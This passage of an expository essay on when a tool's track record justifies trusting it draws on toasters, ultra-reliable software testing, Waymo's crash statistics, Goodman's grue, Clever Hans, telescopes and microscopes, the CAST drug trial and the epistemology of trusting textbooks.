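Laplace's starting assumption does not suit toasters. Before any bread has been toasted, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the first slice will start a fire, which nobody believes. People know that millions of kitchens have toasters and few burn down, so a sensible estimate for the next slice is far below 1/1002 and depends very little on the household's own 1,000 slices.

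### Failures too rare to test for

Some tools have to be extremely reliable. For civil airliners, Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They consider this reasonable because, if a system only just met the requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

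By the 3/n rule, supporting a failure rate of at most one per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one unit. Testing 1,000 units side by side would still take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993 with a stricter example, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 units tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average. They add that a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate, so a proper test would have to be even longer.

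Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day, and each input took a tenth of a second to test, the average total testing time would shrink to 1.32 years. But a flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, and a computer usually needs most of the time between inputs to process each one. Someone also has to check whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

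Engineers can instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour requirement after they removed 23 bugs. But the twenty-third bug would take 340,000 years to appear, on average (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

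Fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's average time to failure at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In a study they cite of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing such a fault makes hardly any difference to reliability, and the fix may introduce a worse one.

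Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention that Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. They claim that nobody can know from testing alone that a new system will do so well. They describe one sensible response from the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines forbade designers to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

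Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion has lasted fairly well. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they say that cheap computers now allow much longer simulated tests. An engineer who has simulated a billion hours must then worry about whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. They also complain that other writers credit them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone can pay for.

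### What earlier evidence adds

The 340,000-year figure applies to someone who relies on the test alone. An engineer can stop testing sooner, but only with strong reasons to expect the system to be reliable. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an engineer can test a program for only a thousand hours but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. The engineer essentially has to believe that it has this chance before the test begins.

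Such a belief is hard to turn into numbers honestly. Bayesian calculations normally need a probability for every possible failure rate, and an engineer who has to supply them all will invent some. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less in a method they call conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer gives a lowest possible failure rate and their confidence, say 90%, that the system already meets a strict design goal. Many sets of beliefs fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test, so that gaps in the engineer's knowledge can't make the system look safer than it is.

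If the test produces no failures, the least favourable case is a system that either only just meets its goal or only just fails the claim under test. The calculation is then the one that updated the odds on Roxanne's gauge:

odds that the claim is true = prior odds × (probability of a clean record at the goal rate ÷ probability of a clean record at the claimed limit)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had estimated how far such cars would need to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the 3/n rule gives 275 million miles without a death. An engineer who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident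 needs 476 million. By the same formula, an engineer who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The saving is less impressive than it looks, because most of the engineer's final confidence was there before the driving began. The engineer starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and finishes at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, so 69 million miles of driving roughly double the odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simulations, from proofs about simple backup systems, and from how often similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be safe. If the 90% was unjustified, the 69 million miles won't support the claim.

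The method of Zhao and colleagues also requires more evidence after deaths have occurred: 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, compared with about 5 billion under the classical calculation. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the engineer gave no reason to believe a stricter claim.

### Driverless cars on the road

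Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has covered almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock proposed. Waymo reports 271 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just support the claim that the cars are as safe as human drivers. Waymo's main comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries, and the 2013 rate covers roads across the whole country, which differ from those in these five areas.

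Injuries are common enough that 271 million miles of driving provide much more evidence about them. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it calculates a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 58.

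Three crashes is a small number, so luck could account for part of the 95% reduction. With three failures instead of none, the 3 in the 3/n rule becomes about 7.8, because a fleet that should expect 7.8 serious crashes would have three or fewer only 5% of the time. Even 7.8 crashes would be about 87% fewer than the 58 for human drivers. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, provided that 58 is the right number to compare with.

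That number is more open to dispute than the mileage. According to Waymo (2026), the comparison uses human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object because the human drivers include distracted people and people in old cars. They think the difference mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. This objection matters more to someone asking whether the driving software beats an attentive person in a new car than to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi.

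The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Driverless-car companies must report bumps that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). On that basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

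The reduction averaged 68% but varied widely between cities. ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the researchers warned that the sample there was small. If Waymo had driven more of its miles in San Francisco and fewer in Phoenix, the same cars would have had a smaller average reduction.

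Analysts also say that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's record is good evidence that a ride in Phoenix is less likely to end in an injury crash than the same ride with an average human driver. On its own, it provides very little evidence about how safe the cars would be in a snowy city where they have never driven.

### What the count assumes

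The 3/n rule works only if the trials are independent. If the danger comes from thick bread, a household that toasts 1,000 slices from identical packets hasn't usefully tested the toaster 1,000 times. The problem is more severe for software. Butler and Finelli point out that programs don't wear out, so whether a program fails depends on the inputs it happens to receive. If a calculator always works the same way, calculating the sine of 75 degrees on it a thousand times amounts to one trial.

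What happens to a car on one mile may be linked to what happened on the mile before. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who isn't sure that successive miles are independent. In its worst case for a driverless fleet, the most likely explanation for the first failure-free miles is that the miles are not independent, and the car may still be more dangerous than an average human driver.

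Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can override a driverless car's planned movement. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions. It twice intervenes when it shouldn't and twice fails to intervene when it should. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. They find that assessors who use such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when they try to be cautious. Correct decisions can also be hard to recognise, because a car that brakes and avoids a crash might have avoided it anyway.

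The tool must also stay the same. A toaster's spring weakens with age, so its performance in the first year is evidence about a slightly different toaster. Companies usually update driverless cars during testing, so Waymo's 271 million miles combine the records of several versions. Littlewood and Strigini are particularly wary of repairs because there is no limit to how much harm a bad one might do. An engineer must therefore see a long run without failures after each repair to trust the program as much as before.

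Finally, the conditions of use must stay the same. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that moves its cars from City A to City B. The cars have driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, which was enough to reach 95% confidence there. If the company is certain that City B is no more dangerous for its cars, it needs no more testing. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death in City B, and if it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

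The last figure is far higher than the 69 million miles needed in City A because the company started there with 90% confidence that its cars met a strict goal. For City B, it has only 80% confidence that things are no worse than in City A, and it has claimed nothing else. Past a certain point, more clean miles in City A weaken the case for City B. They suggest that City A may be unusually easy, which gives more weight to the 20% doubt about City B.

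*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies a similar move, into conditions where difficult situations are rarer. With 200 clean tests in the new conditions and none in the old, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean tests from the old conditions raised it to about 89.9%, where it levelled off. More tests in the old conditions can't remove doubt about whether the old and new conditions are alike.

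### The toaster that works until next year

Even a perfect record under constant conditions supports predictions that contradict each other. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If the chosen date is next New Year's Day, the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the emeralds that miners find next year will be green if the first is true and blue if the second is.

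The same problem arises with the toaster. One hypothesis is that it always toasts safely. Another is that it toasts safely until New Year's Eve and then starts a fire with every slice. Both give this year's record a probability of 1, so, as with Roxanne's readings, even a million slices would leave the odds between them unchanged. The 3/n rule avoids the problem only because it assumes that p doesn't change.

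Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse, blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman suggested instead preferring words that people have often used in successful predictions, but this describes people's habits better than it explains why those habits should work.

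In practice, people dismiss the New Year's Eve hypothesis because they know that nothing in a simple toaster could respond to the date. This is a small argument from design, and it settles a question that a record of a million slices could not. It doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle, because people learned how springs and heating wires behave from earlier records, and one could invent a "grue" version of every law of physics. But an engineer who takes the toaster apart also assumes that springs will work next year as they do now, so the puzzle counts equally against every kind of evidence.

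A tool's behaviour can depend on the date. Many programs written in the twentieth century stored the year as two digits, so they handled dates correctly for decades but would have read 2000 as 1900. Their record before 2000 was no better evidence that they would keep working than that they would work only until 2000. Programmers found the fault by reading the code and by setting the clocks forward.

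Background knowledge also helps people judge how far they can extrapolate. An engineer who has driven a 40-tonne lorry over a bridge can be fairly confident that the bridge will hold a 30-tonne one, because lighter loads generally cause less strain. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software rarely allows this kind of inference. A program may handle inputs of 40 and 30 correctly and fail on 31, because software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable quantity.

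### Inputs unlike those tested

Goodman's argument uses a date, but it works with any feature that separates the inputs in a record from those still to come. Suppose a household has toasted only factory-cut slices and is about to try thick, hand-cut ones. Its toaster might handle both safely, or it might handle factory-cut slices safely and set fire to every hand-cut one. The record would be the same in either case, so it cannot show on its own that the fire rate for hand-cut bread is below 100%.

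A record is more informative if it contains a few slices of the new kind. The two neighbours have identical toasters, but one hand-cuts 2% of slices and the other 80%. If the first has toasted 1,000 slices without a fire, the upper limit on that household's fire rate is 0.3%. Hand-cut slices are 40 times as common next door, and no kind of slice has increased by more than that, so the second neighbour's fire rate can be at most 40 times as high. That gives a limit of 12%, which is still a guarantee but is too high to be much use in practice.

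The guarantee weakens as the two households' slices become easier to tell apart. Suppose someone takes a slice from one of the two kitchens, chosen at random, and asks a guesser which kitchen it came from. If the second neighbour hand-cuts 3% of slices instead of 80%, the best possible guesser is right 50.5% of the time, and the fire rates in the two kitchens can differ by at most one percentage point. At 80%, the best possible guesser is right 89% of the time, and the rates can differ by up to 78 points. If the guesser is always right, the first neighbour's record gives no guarantee about fires in the second kitchen.

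Before relying on a tool's record, a user can sometimes test whether their own cases can be told apart from those in the record. A hospital considering a diagnostic program, for example, can mix its own scans with those from the program's trials and see whether a person or another program can sort them. If they can, the hospital needs either fresh tests on its own scans or a reason to think that the differences don't affect the program. If they can't, the result is only limited reassurance, because the program may respond to a difference that the sorters missed.

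## What experiments on an unopened system can show

A user who suspects that a tool responds to some feature of its inputs can deliberately change that feature and see what happens. Suppose a household always toasts thin slices on setting 3 and thick slices on setting 5, and the thick ones come out darker. Even years of toasting this way won't show whether the setting or the thickness makes the difference, because the two always change together. Toasting a few thin slices on setting 5 should mostly settle the question without opening the toaster.

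An experimenter can test a tool without opening it if she controls what goes in and can see what comes out. She changes one feature of the input and holds the others fixed. If she can't list all the others, she can toss a coin before each trial to decide whether to make the change, so that only chance can link the change to anything she has overlooked.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed to read, do arithmetic and know the calendar, answering questions by tapping a hoof. A commission watched Hans in 1904 and found no trickery, and von Osten seems to have believed the horse had these abilities. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that he then repeated the usual questions with a questioner who did not know the answers. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's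 ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans's public performances could not have revealed that he depended on the questioner. Suppose a horse that could add would get 94% of sums right whoever asked, while a horse that depended on the questioner would get 94% right when the questioner knew the answer but only 10% right otherwise. If the questioner always knows the answer, both horses are equally likely to be right, so their answers don't change the odds between the two explanations. One wrong answer to a questioner who doesn't know the answer multiplies the odds that the horse depends on the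 questioner by 0.90 ÷ 0.06, or 15. Three such wrong answers multiply the odds by more than 3,000, and Pfungst recorded 28.

Pfungst next tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. He fitted the horse with large blinders and stood where Hans could hear him but not see him. Hans got 6% of answers right when he certainly couldn't see the questioner and 89% right when he could. (Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives the 6% as his score when von Osten did not know the answers, which confuses two experiments.) In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Counting these doubtful trials as unseen would have given the misleading result that he got about 53% right without seeing the questioner.

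Von Osten had a rival theory, that Hans could hear questions a person only thought. He tested it by blocking the horse's hearing in various ways. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten thought the horse couldn't hear, and all 28 right when von Osten thought it could. But von Osten knew which trials ought to fail, and Hans was watching him. When Pfungst repeated the tests, he got correct answers even without mentally asking Hans the question.

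By watching von Osten, Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to see the hoof after asking a question, and jerked their heads up slightly at the right number of taps. He then made these movements deliberately. Lowering his head a little was enough to start Hans tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When Pfungst told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. When asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 because Pfungst kept still until then. These tests are much better evidence than the blinders alone, because they show that the head movement was enough to produce an answer, including a wrong one.

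An experimenter can still miss what a system responds to by varying the wrong thing. Mr Schillings, another of Hans's successful questioners, had tried to distract him with various movements and concluded that he did not respond to visual signs. Pfungst found that sideways head movements and all hand movements had no effect, while a small upward jerk of the head stopped Hans at once. A tool with 30 on/off switches has more than a billion combinations of settings, and one switch may matter only when several others are on. This is one reason people also look inside.

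Pfungst concluded that Hans could neither read nor count. His results establish the slightly narrower claim that Hans's correct answers depended on the questioner. They don't rule out an ability to count, because a horse that has always been rewarded for watching for a nod has had little reason to try counting. But the dependence on the questioner is reason enough not to rely on Hans for arithmetic.

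### Ships and moons

Pfungst could find out the right answer to every question he put to Hans. But people often want an instrument because they can't find out the answer any other way. They can first calibrate it by testing it on cases where they know the answer, and then rely on it where they don't.

In August 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up the bell tower of St Mark's, where they could see ships through his telescope about two hours before they could see them with the naked eye. When the ships came into harbour, anybody could check what the telescope had shown. In January 1610 he found four small lights beside Jupiter and concluded that they were moons, although nobody could go there to check.

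As Hacking notes in *Microscopes*, Galileo assumed that the laws of vision are the same in the heavens as on earth, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend used the case to argue that great science owes as much to propaganda as to reason. Some of Galileo's contemporaries also doubted the telescope. Martin Horky, who tried it in Bologna in April 1610, told Kepler that it worked wonderfully on the ground but deceived people about the sky, where some single stars looked double.

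Horky had a point, because a bright dot on a dark background reveals flaws in a lens that a ship in daylight may hide. A distant lamp at night would therefore have been a better test than a ship. An astronomer can also test the telescope on the sky. If a flaw in the glass caused the four extra lights near Jupiter, they would turn with the tube and also appear beside other bright objects. Instead, they stayed near Jupiter and went round it at regular intervals.

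Trusting a telescope to show Jupiter's moons because it shows ships correctly also depends on a small design argument, much like the argument that a toaster won't behave differently on New Year's Eve. Light from a ship and light from Jupiter pass through the same pieces of glass, and glass can't respond to how far the light has come. Without some reason like this to think that the telescope works the same way in the cases we can check and the cases we can't, we could learn nothing about Jupiter from a thousand correctly identified ships.

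### The shrunken grid

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, thinks microscopes deserve less trust than telescopes. On his view, accepting a theory means believing only what it says about things people can observe. Jupiter's moons count as observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but a blood platelet doesn't because it is too small to see with the naked eye.

Hacking (1983) replies that people can shrink something they already know. Technicians draw a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, then reduce it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible, but almost any microscope shows the same squares and letters. Hacking thinks nobody can seriously believe that the disc lacks this pattern.

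Hacking also argues from agreement between instruments. Under an electron microscope, platelets contain small dark dots called dense bodies, which might have been artefacts produced by the instrument rather than parts of the cell. Hacking's teacher, Richard Skaer, mounted slices of platelet on lettered grids so that he could find the same spot again, and compared electron micrographs with pictures from a fluorescence microscope. An electron microscope sends electrons through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope records light that a dye gives off. Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but he changed his mind within five minutes because they appeared in the same places in both sets of pictures.

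Two microscopes must work by different physics for their agreement to be good evidence. Until the 1860s, microscopists debated whether the globules they saw in living tissue, which turned out to be artefacts, were real. Comparing two similar microscopes would not have helped, just as Roxanne's digital fuel display could not expose a stuck float. Even two very different microscopes can share an error if it arises while the specimen is being prepared, for instance when slicing damages the cell.

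Hacking's grid argument can seem circular, because he writes that we know the manufacturing process is reliable "because we can check the results with the microscope". With only one microscope, this would repeat Roxanne's mistake, but he appeals to a dozen kinds that work in unrelated ways. We can also watch the early stages of the shrinking with the naked eye. A drawing keeps its squares and letters at half size and at a quarter, and it would be odd if photography started to scramble them at exactly the size where we can no longer see them unaided.

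Another worry is that different microscopes show the same grid partly because their makers adjust them until familiar objects look right. This doesn't apply to the dense bodies, because nobody had adjusted the microscopes to show them.

Van Fraassen later compared microscope images with reflections of trees in water, which everyone can see although there is no tree in the water. Feser (2026) accepts the similarity but thinks there are also important differences. *Experience generalized* argues that Hacking should not have asked whether we see through a microscope, because any observation gets its authority from a continuous physical connection with the object, whether or not that connection runs through a human eye. That seems the right standard for someone deciding what to rely on, and by that standard a reflection is rather good evidence about the tree on the bank.

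Calibration on a grid still has a limit, and optical theory can say where it lies. In 1873 Ernst Abbe explained how a microscope forms an image of fine, evenly spaced lines. The lines bend some of the light to the side. If the light comes from straight behind them and travels through air, the first bent ray leaves at an angle θ, given by

sin θ = wavelength of the light ÷ distance between the lines

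A lens has to collect the light that the lines bend as well as the light that goes straight through, or the lines won't appear. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 thousandths of a millimetre. Lines five thousandths of a millimetre apart bend it by about 6 degrees, and lines one thousandth apart bend it by about 33 degrees. A lens that accepts light only up to 30 degrees will therefore show the coarser lines clearly and show a blank where the finer ones are.

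Hacking says that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. This is true of most daily use, and a patient user could find the limit of its resolution by viewing finer and finer grids until the lines disappeared. But a user who knew no optics and had tried only coarse grids might mistake a grid too fine to resolve for a smooth surface.

### Drugs with and without a mechanism

Doctors often have to rely on drugs whose workings nobody can explain. Aspirin relieved headaches long before anyone knew how. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for seven decades before John Vane reported in 1971 that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation.

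Cardiologists in the 1980s had the opposite problem, a plausible mechanism that nobody had properly tested. People who have had a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death if their hearts often produce extra beats that start in the lower chambers. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable that the drugs would save lives. But the extra beats might not have caused the deaths, just as Hans's right answers did not come from doing arithmetic.

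The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, from NHLBI, the American heart institute that holds the data, describes the design. Patients had to have at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first gave them one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether the extra beats declined. The researchers then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% to an active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

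By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had reached this second stage. *Preliminary report (1989)* records 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped the part of the trial that tested these two drugs. In the final count, which Journal Watch (1991) summarises, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. These are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

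An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing that the drugs increased deaths. Every patient in the comparison had responded well on the heart monitor, so the drugs were working by the measure doctors could check. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them, and some deaths are unsurprising after heart attacks. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye found the result especially surprising because these patients had been at only moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia.

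The trial did not explain why the drugs killed people, and the final report described the mechanisms as unknown. The preliminary report also left open whether the results applied to other patients who might be given such drugs. The researchers tested moricizine further in a second trial, CAST-II, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1992)* describes how they tried to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped that trial early too, because moricizine also caused excess deaths.

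### Accuracy or explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain, such as lithium, which they have used for half a century to stabilise mood. He was replying to critics who wanted doctors to avoid machine-learning systems that nobody can explain, even if the systems are more accurate than simpler ones. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but medical theories are much less complete. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have some theory of why they should work. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because theory implied that this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

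London therefore thinks that careful testing should come before explanation when doctors know little about the causes. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" and would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician interprets it properly and acts on it, and that clinicians are more likely to reject advice from a system that seems opaque to them. A less accurate system that clinicians understand might therefore do patients more good. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who doubts that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand.

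The gap they describe between accuracy and health is real, and CAST illustrates it well, since the drugs were very good at suppressing extra beats. But researchers can test for this gap without explaining the system, by giving the system to some clinicians and not others and comparing how many of their patients recover. London asks for trials of roughly this kind, so the two sides disagree less about evidence than it seems from their language.

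Applying a trial's results to other patients is a harder problem for London. A doctor who knows how a drug works can sometimes tell when the results won't carry over. Codeine, for example, relieves pain largely because a liver enzyme converts it into morphine, and some people have no working copy of that enzyme. Suppose codeine helps 60% of people with the enzyme and 10% of those without it. In a trial where 5% of patients lacked the enzyme, it would help 57.5% overall. Though accurate for the trial's patients as a group, that figure would greatly overstate the chance of codeine helping a patient without the enzyme, and a larger trial of the same kind would only make the overall figure more precise.

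London could answer that if plausible mechanisms mislead doctors about whether a drug works, they will also mislead them about whom it works for. Sometimes they will, but a doctor needs to know much less to doubt that a result applies to a patient than to predict a drug's effect without one. To predict from theory that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, cardiologists had to be right about everything else the drugs did to the heart. To doubt that codeine will help a particular patient, a doctor needs to know only one step on which its effect depends, and she can check that step with a blood test. If she is wrong, she may order an unnecessary test or choose a different painkiller, which is far less harmful than the cardiologists' mistake of prescribing drugs that killed their patients.

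## Why a reader may trust a textbook

The doctor who doubts that codeine will help a patient probably learned about the liver enzyme from a textbook. Textbooks are tools too, since people rely on them for right answers, but their errors are harder to notice than burnt toast because a false sentence usually looks just like a true one. A reader can therefore use a textbook for years, as Roxanne used her petrol gauge, without finding out how often it is wrong.

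A chemistry student can follow some parts of a textbook, such as a derivation, line by line. But she can't trace the figure it gives for the mass of a sodium atom, which depends on measurements by people she has never met and on somebody copying the result correctly. The physics of a toaster limits what it can do, but paper and ink can carry false sentences as easily as true ones. A textbook is therefore reliable only if its authors, editors, reviewers and earlier readers have kept errors out.

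### Taking an author's word

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything people say or write that others might learn from. Most accept testimony as an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when it works (Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018).

Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think a reader needs positive reasons to believe that a source is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Some reductionists ask only for reasons to think that testimony is reliable in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains why even this is hard to supply. If I check Alice's claim by asking Bill, I need to know that Bill is reliable, and hardly anyone has personally checked many claims about history or medicine. Elizabeth Fricker adds that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability, since people are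 usually right about what music they like and often wrong about politics. She asks instead for reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion.

The chemistry student would find Fricker's demand difficult to meet. She may know that her teacher chose the book and that a respected publisher printed it, but she knows most of this because people told her. Small children have even less evidence, and Fricker has suggested exempting them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks children may have more evidence than it seems, because the first things adults tell them concern cats and toys that both can see. This gives the student a long record of people telling the truth about things in front of them, but that record is much weaker evidence that they tell the truth about sodium atoms.

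Anti-reductionists, including Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and C. A. J. Coady more recently, think that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. On this view, a student may believe her textbook from the first page, but it seems she may also believe an anonymous blog. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook containing a report, apparently in English, that hungry tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be odd to believe it.

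Lackey's own view lies between the two. A reader needs only enough reasons to make relying on the source not irrational, but the source must also actually be reliable. The student easily meets the first condition. Whether she meets the second depends on the book, so a classmate with equally good reasons and a worse book might not be justified. Neither student can use the second condition to choose a book, and the customer comparing espresso machines has the same problem.

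Another of Lackey's cases applies to textbooks. Stella, a creationist, teaches her class from the standard books that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Her pupils still seem to learn it from her. A large textbook may likewise contain claims that none of its authors could defend alone, and readers can still learn from it if the people who produced it had good ways of catching mistakes.

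The three views differ most over a reader who knows nothing about the source, and few students are in that position. Goldman describes a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. The driver may be entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Evidence about the source can strengthen or destroy whatever entitlement a reader starts with.

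### Spot checks and exercises

The student can check some of the book's claims against measurements that a standards laboratory publishes. If she checks 20 and finds no error, the calculation for the toaster applies with claims in place of slices:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or about 14%

A book with 5,000 claims could therefore still contain almost 700 false ones. To bring the limit down to about 1%, she would have to check 300 claims without finding an error, and even then the book could contain about 50 false claims. If one of the first 20 claims she checks is false, the limit rises to about 22%.

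These limits hold only if she picks the claims at random. Most readers check what they already know, and those claims are likely to be more accurate than the rest because authors, editors and earlier readers know them too. Suppose a book contains 1,000 familiar claims, of which 0.2% are false, and 3,000 obscure ones, of which 5% are false, so that its overall error rate is 3.8%. A reader who checks 300 of the familiar claims has a 49% chance of finding no error, and may then conclude that the whole book has an error rate below 1%. If she had picked 300 claims at random from the whole book, her chance of finding no error would have been about one in 180,000. Finding errors in familiar claims is a reason to doubt the rest of a book, but finding none is only weak evidence that the rest is accurate.

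If a student's answers to the exercises match the ones at the back of the textbook, she has probably understood the method. But if the book teaches a wrong formula, its authors may have used the same formula to work out the printed answers, so a match doesn't show that the formula is right.

A reader can check a chemistry textbook by experiment. According to any such book, heating baking soda turns it into sodium carbonate, steam and carbon dioxide, and the masses of the atoms imply that 10 grams will leave 6.3 grams of solid. If the solid were sodium hydroxide instead, only 4.8 grams would remain, and a cheap scale can measure the difference. The weighing tests the equation together with the atomic masses of four elements, since most large errors in them would change the result. Because claims in chemistry depend heavily on each other, a few experiments can support a large part of the book,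 though not its historical dates.

### When several books agree

Agreement between two books is good evidence only if the second author would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman shows this with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Applied to books, his calculation is:

odds that a claim is true = prior odds × (probability that book X contains it if it is true ÷ the same if it is false) × (probability that book Y also contains it, given that X does, if it is true ÷ the same if it is false)

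If Y's author copies everything in X, the last ratio is 1, so Y adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y's author copies only 40% of X's claims but chooses them without regard to whether they are true.

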